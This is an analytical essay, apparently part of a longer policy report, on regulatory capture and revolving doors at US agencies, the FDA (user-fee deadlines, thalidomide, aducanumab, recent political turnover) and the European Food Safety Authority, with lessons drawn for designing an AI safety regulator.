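This supports critics of insulation more than anything in the bank or patent studies does. Kalmenovitz and colleagues argue that an agency with more autonomy gives its staff skills that firms value more highly, so insulation might even strengthen industry's pull. But the insulated agencies also tended to oversee industries with higher pay, which would attract their staff under any form of political control. Clustering also appeared at NASA, which is not a good example of an insulated regulator.

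It is less certain whether these officials were also lenient. The agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork requirements than others, after adjustments for staffing, powers and independence. However, an agency could also require less paperwork because it has a narrower job or writes simpler rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between agencies is not a clean experiment, and take no position on whether the lighter burden was bad for the public.

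A comparison within one agency provides better evidence. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, an October 2023 summary, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that securities lawyers above the pay threshold enforced more after the ban began to apply to them in 2014. If lawyers got private jobs by being tough, making those jobs harder to take should have weakened enforcement. The result is hard to reconcile with the findings of deHaan and colleagues, although they studied lawyers who were litigating cases in an earlier period.

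In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), Christopher Adolph found that central bankers' careers predicted the policies they chose, even where the law made them independent. Those from private finance tended to favour lower inflation than those who had risen through government. Adolph argues that legal independence leaves career incentives in place, and that governments can still influence an independent bank by choosing whom to appoint.

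A central banker with a career in finance does not necessarily serve the industry by keeping inflation low, since low inflation may be good policy. In a study of several countries, governors who pushed for financial deregulation did not improve their chances of a prestigious job in the industry. Finance ministers who pursued liberalising reforms were more likely to be hired by financial firms afterwards, especially if they came from left-leaning parties. This suggests that the politicians had more to gain from pleasing the industry than the insulated officials did.

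### Longer bans or closer supervision

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, like the waits that many states impose on utility commissioners. But officials can easily avoid one that applies only above a salary threshold, as the federal ban shows. Doubling the length of that ban would double τ in the formula above, so the official in the example would give up 16% of her pay to escape it. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching 2025) found that congressional staff also adjusted their pay to stay below a similar threshold.

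Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their model to predict how other policies would affect leniency. The table compares their July and October versions with the results that Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) reported in April.

| Estimate | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with clustering | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of staff who held down their pay there | 32% | 31% | 49% |
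| Change in leniency with a two-year ban | −2% | −0.11% | −0.5% |
| Change in leniency with no ban | almost +3% | +1.3% | +1.7% |
| Change in leniency if its cost to officials doubles | not reported | −50.3% | −50% |

The estimates changed considerably in six months, so the exact figures are not very reliable. In all three versions, though, changing the length of the ban has a small effect. This is partly because the federal ban is weak. A former official can advise her new employer's clients on the day she leaves, as long as she doesn't contact her old agency herself.

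Closer supervision appears far more effective, but that result comes largely from an assumption. Suppose an official gains b for each unit of leniency l, while her expected penalty from being caught is ½ × γ × l². She does best by choosing l = b ÷ γ, so doubling γ halves l regardless of the estimate of b. The model shows what would happen if a watchdog could double the expected penalty for any given level of leniency, but not that any real watchdog can do so.

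Each remedy might also drive away capable people. The model predicts that a two-year ban would reduce recruitment by only about 0.1%, and that closer supervision would reduce it by 3% to 4%. But it doesn't account for applicants' ability, and the most able officials have the best outside offers. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated bank regulators left sooner. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008.

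Restricting where officials can work after they leave could also hurt the patent office. Excluding patents granted to their future employers and nearby firms, the patents approved by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues'. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone don't justify such restrictions, because the prospect of a good job may attract better examiners and make them work harder.

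Evidence from state legislatures suggests that revolving-door laws can affect who runs for office as well as how many people do. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared legislatures before and after they adopted such laws and found that fewer new candidates ran, with the largest fall among independents and moderates. Legislators aren't regulators, but an AI body might face a similar problem if a long ban put off engineers who wanted to spend a few years in government and left it with applicants who had strong views about the industry. Law and Long found that utility commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise, which suggests a similar drawback.

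Because the patterns differ so much between agencies, a single government-wide ban is hard to justify. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes this point by contrasting the patent results with studies of other agencies. A narrower rule could bar officials from cases involving a firm they are discussing a job with. It would deter fewer recruits than a ban, but it would miss the favours that patent examiners did for firms they might have joined but never did.

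For an AI body, a more promising safeguard may be having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of tests without seeing the original verdict. This would make it riskier for evaluators to be lenient without barring them from later industry jobs, and an agency could do it whether or not the agency was under a minister's direction. The agency would have to set aside staff time for the repeat tests. The patent office required a supervisor to approve every decision, but busy supervisors mostly just signed.

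## Reputation and industry fees at the US Food and Drug Administration

An official who could earn more by pleasing a company may still refuse to do so, because she would lose the respect of people whose opinion she values. If officials' concern for their reputation is strong enough, it could replace the pressure from voters that insulation removes, and the fourth premise would be wrong. The best-known study of this idea is about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.

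The FDA is part of the health department and the president can dismiss its commissioner, so it isn't an insulated agency. But few people choose a candidate because of a drug approval, so voters put little direct pressure on most of its decisions. Industry has strong influence by comparison, because drug companies have helped pay for the agency's reviews since 1992.

### What officials want to be known for

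Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and Power*, argues that the FDA's power over the drug industry comes mainly from its reputation, which also limits what it can do. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define a reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation's abilities, intentions, history and mission, spread across several audiences. For the FDA these include Congress, the courts, the press, patients, scientists and the drug companies themselves. Henry Miller, a former FDA official who reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, quotes Carpenter's four kinds of reputation:

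- performance: whether the agency gets its decisions right
- technical: whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so
- procedural: whether it follows the procedures that law and science suggest
- moral: whether it shows compassion to the people its decisions affect, and stays free of improper influence

These can conflict. Letting dying patients have an unproven drug may look compassionate to their families and incompetent to statisticians.

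In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature that fixes an agency's budget regardless of what the agency reports gives up a way to reward honesty. Reputation could replace that reward, because doctors and scientists would respect an honest agency, as long as they find out what it knew. *Regulating by Repute*, a review of Carpenter's book, presents his history as an answer to theories that expect every regulator to be corrupted, because Carpenter thinks American drug regulation went well for decades.

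But the companies are also an audience, and an agency that cared most about their good opinion could protect its reputation by being lenient. The theory therefore predicts that an agency will resist industry only where other audiences matter more to it.

### Thalidomide and the fear of visible mistakes

In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a drug onto the market after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept sending the application back, although the company repeatedly pressed her and her superiors to approve it. She later asked about reports of nerve damage. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application in March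 1962.

The drug injured thousands of children in other countries. Far fewer were injured in America, mostly by tablets that Merrell had given doctors to try on their patients. Newspapers praised Kelsey as a heroine in the summer of 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. That October, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Carpenter treats the episode as the moment when the agency's reputation and power took their lasting form.

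Kelsey could not have known about the birth defects when she first objected to thalidomide, so the good result that made the agency famous was partly luck. But her doubts about the evidence were sound, and people outside the agency could see that. Elected politicians also played a part by changing the law while the public was alarmed. Reputation and electoral accountability worked together in this case, so it can't show that reputation would be enough without voters.

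FDA officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one. If they approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, reporters write about them and Congress holds hearings. If they delay a good drug, the people who die waiting usually never learn that it could have saved them. Miller, who worked at the agency for about 15 years, writes that the first kind of error can end a career while the second attracts little attention. He thinks this makes regulators far too cautious, and cites larger trials and the sharply rising cost of developing a drug as evidence. Those trends may have other causes, such as diseases that are harder to treat. Still, if he is even partly right, concern for its reputation can make a regulator strict, even too strict, without pressure from voters.

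A strong reputation may also make an agency harder to correct. *Reputation-Sourced Authority* argues that such a reputation weakens politicians' ability and motivation to oversee the agency, because they must compete with its standing and with the audiences that support it. A trusted agency can gain some insulation from politicians that isn't granted by statute, so its mistakes may last longer.

### Fees and the review clock

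For two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no binding time limits on its reviews of new drugs. Critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Under the bargain in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees, the agency would hire more reviewers, and companies and patients would get faster decisions.

According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), the agency had six months to review each new application for a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant improvement or treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy. It had 12 months for other drugs, cut to ten in 1997. The agency had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

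This gives officials a reason to hurry that competes with their concern for reputation. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, a loss of money is certain, measurable and quick, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. In simplified form:

expected loss of standing = p × q × L

Here p is how much rushing raises the chance of a serious safety failure, q is the chance that people notice the failure and trace it to the agency, and L is how much standing the agency would then lose. Suppose that the agency loses 2 units of standing if it misses a deadline, p is 3 percentage points, and L is 100 units. If people are certain to blame the agency for a failure (q = 1), its expected loss from rushing is 3 units, so it does better to miss the deadline. If they would blame it only half the time (q = 0.5), the expected loss falls to 1.5 units and it does better to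 rush.

Fees don't necessarily favour approval, though. A rejection meets the review deadline as well as an approval does, and Carpenter and colleagues note that it often returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. A company also can't take its application to a friendlier American regulator, as savings banks could when they disliked the Office of Thrift Supervision. The danger comes mainly from tying the money to speed, and a legislature could charge the same fees without doing so.

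### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes, said the agency's records contained errors too, and published new figures that he believed supported the same conclusion. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of others. That is about 13 drugs, compared with about four at the lower rate, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

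In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues used more data and first examined timing, in 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. After 1992, that chance was about eight times higher for priority drugs in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, than in the fourth, and nearly twelve times higher than in the eighth. Before 1992, there were fewer approvals in the sixth month than in either of the other two, so there is little doubt that the deadlines changed when the agency acted.

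To see whether they also made decisions worse, Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs after approval. They compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest:

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.3 times |
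| Company stops selling one form of the drug | 1.5 times, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect |

Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may cluster at the deadline, and they may cause more trouble later even if the deadline has no effect. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. They also report similar results from comparing these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. Those steps reduce the problem, but reviewers may see warning signs in a file that none of the variables capture.

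In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the study contains clear data errors and leaves out obvious explanations. When they corrected the errors and accounted for those explanations, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Two of the three had signed the FDA's letter criticising the 2008 study, so they weren't neutral, but by then Carpenter's group wasn't either. It is reasonable to conclude that deadlines bunch approvals together and that nobody has settled how much harm this does.

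Regulators also rush when no fee is at stake. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. They attribute this to officials hurrying to meet internal production targets. If so, some of the FDA's problems would remain even if taxpayers funded it entirely.

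### Speed that patients want

Critics of the capture explanation point out that AIDS activists, as well as companies, asked for faster reviews. The activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because people were dying while waiting for treatments. Carpenter and colleagues say the deadlines were meant to benefit both drug companies and patients, especially organised ones. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall.

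If a new drug prevents 2,000 deaths a year, approving it six months sooner saves 1,000 people. Rushed approvals would have to cause many deaths to offset that gain before anyone could say that the policy had moved away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. The bargain was also public, and Congress voted to renew it in 1997, 2002 and 2007.

This reply is persuasive about why deadlines exist, but less so about their details. Patients want quick access to safe drugs, and if the 2012 findings are right, they lost some safety without agreeing to it. Many patient groups also take money from drug companies, so their support for faster review isn't always independent of the industry.

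The movement of staff is similarly hard to interpret. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 left and 15 of those later worked or consulted for the drug industry. HealthExec reports that 27 were still at the agency, and that Bien and Prasad thought they had probably missed some moves to industry because they couldn't trace everyone's career.

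Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, quotes the researchers' concern about whether reviewers who leave for industry "indefatigably act in the public interest". The researchers didn't examine how the reviewers had treated any drug, so their figures show that an industry job is a common next step, but not whether the prospect of one affects approvals. Testing that would require linking reviewers' decisions to their later employers, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners.

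### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped its two main trials because they seemed bound to fail, then reanalysed the data and argued that one had worked. None of the 11 outside advisers the FDA consulted endorsed that trial as the main evidence that the drug helped patients.

The agency approved aducanumab anyway through a faster route called accelerated approval, which lets officials rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement they expect to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, the surrogate endpoint was the reduction of a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Reshma Ramachandran told a congressional hearing on user fees that nobody had validated this measure and that the agency had approved the drug despite experts' concerns about serious safety risks (*Written Testimony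 of Reshma Ramachandran*).

Three of the advisers resigned in protest. Two House committees later reported that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen. Such close cooperation is more suspicious than an ordinary disagreement about evidence, but it can be a misguided attempt to help patients. The Alzheimer's Association, a large patient group, had campaigned for approval, and no drug on the market slowed the disease. An official could have believed she was protecting the agency's moral reputation with families while damaging its technical reputation with scientists.

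Concern for reputation didn't prevent the approval, even though the agency knew beforehand that its own advisers would object. The most effective restraint came later from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, which decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Few people used the drug, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling it. This arrangement resembles Barkow's suggestion that agencies share powers, because Biogen had to convince a second public body that had its own experts and a reason to question the price.

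### Political intervention since 2025

For decades the FDA had more independence in practice than in law. Directors of its main centres typically stayed for years under both Republican and Democratic administrations, according to The Independent's *FDA names former pharmaceutical company executive to oversee US drug program*. By July 2025 new people held nearly all its senior posts. The government had forced out the long-serving head of vaccines, and about 2,000 staff had lost their jobs in cuts across the health department. An agency's reputation may make politicians reluctant to interfere, but it can't stop a government willing to accept the political damage.

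George Tidmarsh, who had founded and led several drug companies, took over the drug centre that July. He resigned within months, after officials placed him on leave over allegations that he had misused his authority. In November, KFF Health News' *Cancer Scientist Richard Pazdur Picked As FDA's Top Drug Regulator* (2025) reported that Richard Pazdur, who had long worked at the agency, would replace him.

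The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026 after the White House had pressed him to authorise flavoured e-cigarettes. KRWG's *FDA commissioner is set to resign after tumultuous tenure* (2026) quotes a federal health official as saying that the dispute "came down to the fruit-flavored vape issue", and CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* cites several sources on the pressure. Makary later said that tobacco companies had exploited their connections, though he has an interest in that account. If that account is right, an industry influenced the regulator through the president. Insulation would block that route, so the case would count against the third premise.

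Politicians have pushed the agency towards strictness as well. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then its second most senior official, told staff to delay a decision on a Covid vaccine made by Novavax, which the FDA approved a month later with new restrictions. She also helped run a programme that speeds up reviews of drugs the administration favours. In early 2026 the agency refused to consider a flu vaccine from Moderna, then reversed itself within days, and drug companies asked whether they could still rely on it to be predictable. Taken together, these events are hard to describe as either capture by the drug industry or voters demanding stricter rules.

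The administration named Brenner acting FDA commissioner on 30 November 2026, two weeks after withdrawing its nominee for the permanent post, Heidi Overton. Hindustan Times' *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner* reports that Overton lacked support in Congress, and that the Democrats' coming control of the Senate could make it harder to confirm anyone else. The next deputy commissioner for drugs, Jeff Vacirca, is a cancer doctor who sits on the boards of two health companies, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*.

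Political interference at the FDA isn't new. Miller recalls that in an earlier administration the agency approved a doubtful female condom after the health secretary said that delay was unacceptable. But recent leaders have also weakened one way outsiders can judge the agency. Under Makary, it removed long-standing warnings from some hormone treatments without the usual meeting of outside advisers, a process he called "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". He had a point about conflicts of interest, which have also hurt the European food agency's reputation. But without the meeting, other scientists have a harder time telling whether the warnings were unnecessary or officials simply wanted them gone.

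### When reputation restrains a regulator

The FDA's concern for its reputation gave it the most reason to resist a company when people could see the harm, trace it to a particular decision and ask independent experts whether that decision had been careless. With thalidomide, the injuries were unmistakable, Kelsey's name was on the file, and doctors outside the agency could judge whether her questions had been sensible.

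Drugs approved near a deadline lack some of the conditions under which concern for its reputation restrains the agency. One elderly patient's heart attack doesn't show that reviewers were in a hurry. Researchers needed hundreds of approvals to look for a link between deadlines and safety problems, and they still dispute whether there is one. With the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the agency was clearly responsible for the decision, and experts condemned it. But the agency approved the drug, which caused no sudden wave of victims and could be expected to win gratitude from some patients.

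The public would struggle to judge an AI safety body by its record because the worst harms it guards against should be rare. Suppose that a careless body lets through one disastrous model in every 50 it approves and a careful one lets through one in 200. After 20 approvals, the careless body still has a 67% chance of a spotless record, compared with 90% for the careful one, so a spotless record would be weak evidence of care. Delay may be more visible than it is for medicines, since a developer can announce that a finished model is waiting and customers can complain. The asymmetry that makes drug regulators cautious might then be weaker, or even reversed.

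Whether people could trace a failure to an AI regulator depends on its powers. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI, under which developers would need permission much as drug companies do. A regulator that had approved a model would find it hard to escape blame for a disaster. An advisory body could say, sometimes truthfully, that the developer had ignored its advice, changed the model after the test, or failed to stop users from removing the model's safeguards.

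Confidential testing is the most serious obstacle. Staff who wanted a reputation for competence would have to earn it from the company they were judging, because no other outsider would see their work. Drug companies have trade secrets too, but the FDA's advisers often discuss the evidence and vote on it in public, which is how outsiders learned of the objections to aducanumab before the FDA approved it.

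An AI body could use a similar panel, with full access to the tests and the right to publish its vote while keeping dangerous details secret. A separate investigator could open the records after a serious accident, so the evaluators would expect someone to check their reasoning. The body could also publish how often outsiders found, within six months of a model's release, a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. Such misses should be much more common than disasters, and scientists could use them to judge the body before anyone was hurt.

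## Conflicts of interest at the European Food Safety Authority

The FDA approved aducanumab over the objections of its outside advisers, but at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), outside scientists write the agency's conclusions, so their ties to companies matter more. The European Union founded EFSA in 2002 to let scientists assess food risks without political pressure. Mad cow disease and dioxin in Belgian food had shaken trust in how governments handled those risks. Within ten years, critics were accusing the agency of being too close to industry. EFSA responded by tightening its conflict-of-interest rules, but politicians did not take control of its scientists' conclusions.

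### Scientists who advise and politicians who decide

A new pesticide, food additive or genetically modified crop typically goes through three steps:

1. The company pays for safety studies and submits them with its application.
2. A panel of outside scientists reviews the evidence and adopts an opinion on the risk. EFSA's own staff act as the panel's secretariat.
3. The European Commission and the member states decide whether to allow the product.

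This resembles the division of work that Alesina and Tabellini's criteria suggested for AI. EFSA also doesn't rely on applicants' fees, whereas the FDA partly does. It received just under €73 million from the EU for 2010, according to FoodNavigator's *MEPs delay EFSA budget approval over conflict of interest and spending concerns* (2012).

EFSA's weak point is its reliance on outsiders for information. The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) reports that around 1,200 outside experts are involved in EFSA's work. Most of the opinions and decisions that EFSA and three similar agencies prepare also use research that industry carried out or financed. The auditors accept that some conflicts of interest are inevitable where expertise is scarce and companies compete for the same people.

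### A job at Syngenta

Suzy Renckens ran EFSA's unit on genetically modified organisms for five years, until 31 March 2008. On 15 May she started work on biotechnology regulation at Syngenta, a company that sells genetically modified plants. EU staff rules required former agency staff to report any job they intended to take within two years of leaving. The agency could then forbid the job or attach conditions, but if it did not reply within 30 working days, it was considered to have consented.

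Renckens emailed her former colleagues about her new job four days after she had started it. EFSA has no record of acting on the news until November 2009, when Testbiotech, a German campaign group, asked about the move. By then she had met with the agency several times as a representative of her new employer.

EFSA saw no conflict in Renckens's move because her unit only supported the panel, and only the panel could approve an opinion. Testbiotech replied that the head of the unit could still prepare decisions, draft guidelines and meet companies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, thought EFSA might be right about the conflict but had looked at it too narrowly. Renckens had presumably learned how the panels worked during her five years in charge of the unit, and her new job seemed to involve close contact with the agency. EFSA also couldn't produce any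 record of assessing the move. The Ombudsman called its handling of the case maladministration.

In 2012 EFSA conceded that it had "regrettably" not followed up the information, according to *EFSA admits failure on revolving doors* (2012) by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops. The Ombudsman closed the case in May 2013. He accepted that EFSA had improved its procedures for departing staff, but held that it had still not properly acknowledged its failure. He also wanted EFSA to treat negotiating for an industry job while in office as a possible conflict of interest in itself, but EFSA agreed only in part. Officials may favour a future employer before they leave, as patent examiners did with law firms they later joined.

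The inquiry is good evidence that EFSA's procedures failed. But the Ombudsman did not examine whether the unit had been lenient with Syngenta's products, so the case is much weaker evidence about biased decisions than the patent study is.

### The chair's resignation and Parliament's vote

Diána Bánáti, who chaired EFSA's management board, was also a director of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food, chemical and pharmaceutical companies finance. After press reports about this in 2010, she gave up her conflicting positions and the board re-elected her as chair, according to GMWatch's *EFSA chief resigns industry position*. She left EFSA at the agency's request on 8 May 2012. Agence Europe's *Diana Banati resigns from board over conflict of interests* (2012) attributes her departure to a new post at ILSI.

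Two days later the European Parliament voted on whether to sign off EFSA's accounts for 2010, as it does for each agency every year in a procedure called discharge. It postponed the decision by 321 votes to 306, with 14 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *2010 discharge*, its reasons included the chair's links to ILSI, Renckens's move, and repeated allegations about experts on two of the panels. Other reasons had nothing to do with industry, such as the cost of meetings of the 15-member board, which averaged €92,630 each, nearly three times as much as at the next most expensive agency.

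The European Parliament asked EFSA to treat current or recent participation in the activities of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) as a conflict of interest for board members, panel members and staff. It also asked for yearly figures on conflicts, revolving-door cases and penalties. EFSA told Parliament that it would exclude for five years any expert who broke its rules. Parliament signed off EFSA's accounts in October, after EFSA's new independence rules took effect in July.

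Discharge concerns money that an agency has already spent, so postponing it neither cut EFSA's funds nor changed any scientific opinion. It could work only by embarrassing the agency and making its director give a public explanation. The Greens/EFA group claimed in *EU agencies* (2012) that pressure from Parliament had brought about Bánáti's resignation. The timing fits, but whatever Parliament did, she would have had trouble chairing EFSA while working for ILSI.

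The vote also cannot have caused all of the new rules. EFSA published its rules for screening experts on 5 March, two months before the vote, according to its *52nd Management Board meeting*. By then the Ombudsman had sent his draft recommendations, and Parliament had asked the Court of Auditors to investigate. The combined pressure probably mattered more than any single source of it.

Parliamentary sign-off on the accounts is still an unusual check, because it lets elected politicians punish an agency for its conduct without choosing its conclusions. It depends on campaigners and auditors to find the problems, since few legislators would read thousands of declarations of interest. A legislator who disliked an opinion on pesticides could also abuse the process by voting against the accounts and citing conflicts of interest as the reason.

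### Which ties count as a conflict

The Court of Auditors reported in October 2012 that none of the four agencies it examined, EFSA and the agencies for aviation, chemicals and medicines, had managed conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced systems. EFSA's experts declared their interests every year and again before each meeting, and two had already resigned after EFSA opened proceedings against them for breach of trust.

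The auditors objected mostly to how EFSA judged the declarations of interest. After criticism in the media, two board members gave up positions in a non-profit organisation funded mainly by the food and farming industry. Six experts with links to the same organisation remained at EFSA. Most members of one scientific body had previously advocated the concept they were supposed to assess. In another case, two experts were advising a private organisation on a concept while reviewing the same concept for EFSA. The agency had found no conflict of interest in either case.

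The majority who had promoted a concept may have had no money at stake and might simply have believed in it. That is closer to what Kwak calls cultural capture than to being paid for an opinion, and a rule about payments would not cover it.

Campaigners counted more kinds of industry ties as conflicts of interest than EFSA did. In March 2012 Corporate Europe Observatory claimed in *European Parliament cracks down on EFSA* that many panel members had links with ILSI, and welcomed a demand that EFSA treat work on ILSI's task forces as a conflict. The number of experts with a conflict depends on which ties are counted. On a hypothetical panel of 20 scientists, two advise a company whose product is under review, another five have had research grants from industry in the past five years, and another six have only attended workshops that industry paid for. The share with a conflict is 10% if only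 the advisers are counted, 35% if the grant recipients are added, and 65% if the workshop attendees are added as well.

Excluding all 13 would leave the panel with seven members, who might know less about the products. EFSA claimed that its 2012 rules let it use the best available expertise while protecting its independence. That is hard to verify, but the argument about expertise has merit, because the auditors also found that suitable experts were scarce. *EFSA evaluation of performance 2017-2024*, by the European Public Health Association, also lists the recruitment of experts among EFSA's problems, and the association has no obvious reason to defend industry.

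EFSA could let a scientist with a conflict of interest attend as an observer without a vote, or keep her out of the discussion of one product, rather than exclude her entirely. The panel can then draw on her knowledge without letting her decide the conclusion, although she may still sway colleagues who trust her. The medicines agency had a clearer method for deciding such cases, a table that matched each kind of interest to a fixed restriction. This leaves officials less room to excuse people they respect, but the auditors found that the medicines agency had sometimes misapplied its table.

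EFSA tightened its rules again in 2017, with a two-year cooling-off period for scientists who had worked for or advised companies with an interest in a panel's subject. Unlike the American ban on lobbying a former agency, this rule restricts people before they join, so it can't remove the hope of a later industry job. The auditors had pointed out in 2012 that EU staff rules on later employment did not cover outside experts or board members.

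### Glyphosate and the studies that companies pay for

Screening experts doesn't help much if the evidence they read is incomplete. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The cancer agency had relied on publicly available research, while EFSA had also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. Such studies can be worth using because they often follow standard test methods, but outsiders could not check them properly and had to rely on EFSA's account of the data.

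In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and have public authorities commission the studies behind pesticide approvals. The Commission rejected a ban but proposed the Transparency Regulation, which became law in 2019 and has applied since March 2021. Companies still pay for most studies, but they now have to notify EFSA in advance of any study they intend to use in an application. NutraIngredients' *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025) reports that citizens can read the studies companies submit and that the approval process includes public consultations. According to EUbusiness, the Commission can also send inspectors to laboratories and, in exceptional circumstances, ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify the evidence.

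Advance notification addresses selective reporting. Suppose a substance is harmful and each study has a 30% chance of missing the harm. A company that runs one study and submits it has a 30% chance of looking safe. If it secretly runs four and submits only the best, the chance that at least one of them misses the harm is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

If a company plans four studies but submits only one, a register lets EFSA see this and ask for the other three. Publishing the studies then lets other scientists check whether the panel interpreted them correctly. Public data also reduces what firms can gain from an agency's silence, which is the danger in Laffont and Tirole's model.

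The register can't correct a badly designed study, and the company still chooses the laboratory. Even so, an AI regulator could copy the register fairly directly by requiring developers to register a safety test before running it. Publishing the results would be harder than for food, because some would show criminals what a model can do.

### Two agencies and one chemical

Carpenter's theory of agency reputation implies that accusations of industry influence should change how an agency works. Rimkutė tested this in *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (2018), using the case of bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. She compared EFSA with ANSES, the French food safety agency, using documents, 13 interviews and her observation of a public meeting. Both agencies had strong scientific staff, faced the same uncertain evidence and left the final decision to others.

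In September 2011 ANSES, the French food safety agency, warned that bisphenol A had health effects even at low doses, and France later banned it from all food packaging. EFSA had concluded in 2006 and 2010 that people's exposure was safe, and it reached the same conclusion in January 2015. ANSES had assessed whether the chemical could cause harm without estimating how likely that was, while EFSA had weighed all the evidence to judge the risk at the doses people received.

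Rimkutė attributes each agency's choice of method to the threats it faced. French campaigners, consumers, ministers and legislators all wanted protection, so the worst thing ANSES could do was seem indifferent to pregnant women and babies. EFSA's critics were divided. Campaigners accused it of relying on industry's data and experts, the plastics industry wanted it to contradict the French, and most governments did not join France in asking for a ban. No one group could impose a conclusion on EFSA, but together they could destroy its scientific authority, so it stressed the rigour of its methods.

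The comparison gives critics of insulation some support, since united public pressure coincided with a stricter assessment in France. But ANSES was also formally independent, so legal independence doesn't explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't prove that reputation caused either result. EFSA held the same view before and after the dispute, which suggests that the threats affected the thoroughness and presentation of its work more than its conclusion. With only one chemical to compare, it is also hard to rule out an honest disagreement about method.

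Although the 2015 opinion on bisphenol A was rigorous, EFSA reversed it in 2023 after newer studies. It cut the daily intake it considered safe by a factor of 20,000 and concluded that the chemical posed a health concern. New evidence can justify such a reversal, so it doesn't show that industry had influenced the 2015 opinion.

### Stricter rules, unproven opinions

EFSA's rules and disclosures have clearly changed since 2008, but the official inquiries did not examine whether its opinions have improved. The auditors said they had not judged individual conflicts of interest and could not assess how the agencies evaluated industry-funded research.

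Later evaluations have added little direct evidence to fill this gap. EFSA published external evaluations in 2005, 2012 and 2018. The Transparency Regulation then made the Commission responsible for them, with the first due by 28 March 2026 and another every five years, according to DG SANTE's *Information on Commission's evaluation of EFSA's performance (2017-2024)* (2024). Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025) reports that a public consultation for the Commission's first evaluation drew 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities. Respondents rated EFSA's expertise highest on biological hazards and contaminants. The public health association wrote that the agency had become more transparent and independent. These opinions about EFSA's reputation can't show whether its scientists judge risks more accurately than before.

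A better test would compare opinions from before and after the reforms to see how often later evidence overturned them and whether panels with more industry ties found fewer risks. Researchers would have to account for some panels assessing more dangerous substances than others. They would also need a measure of error that didn't treat every strict opinion as correct. The published studies and declarations should make this work easier.

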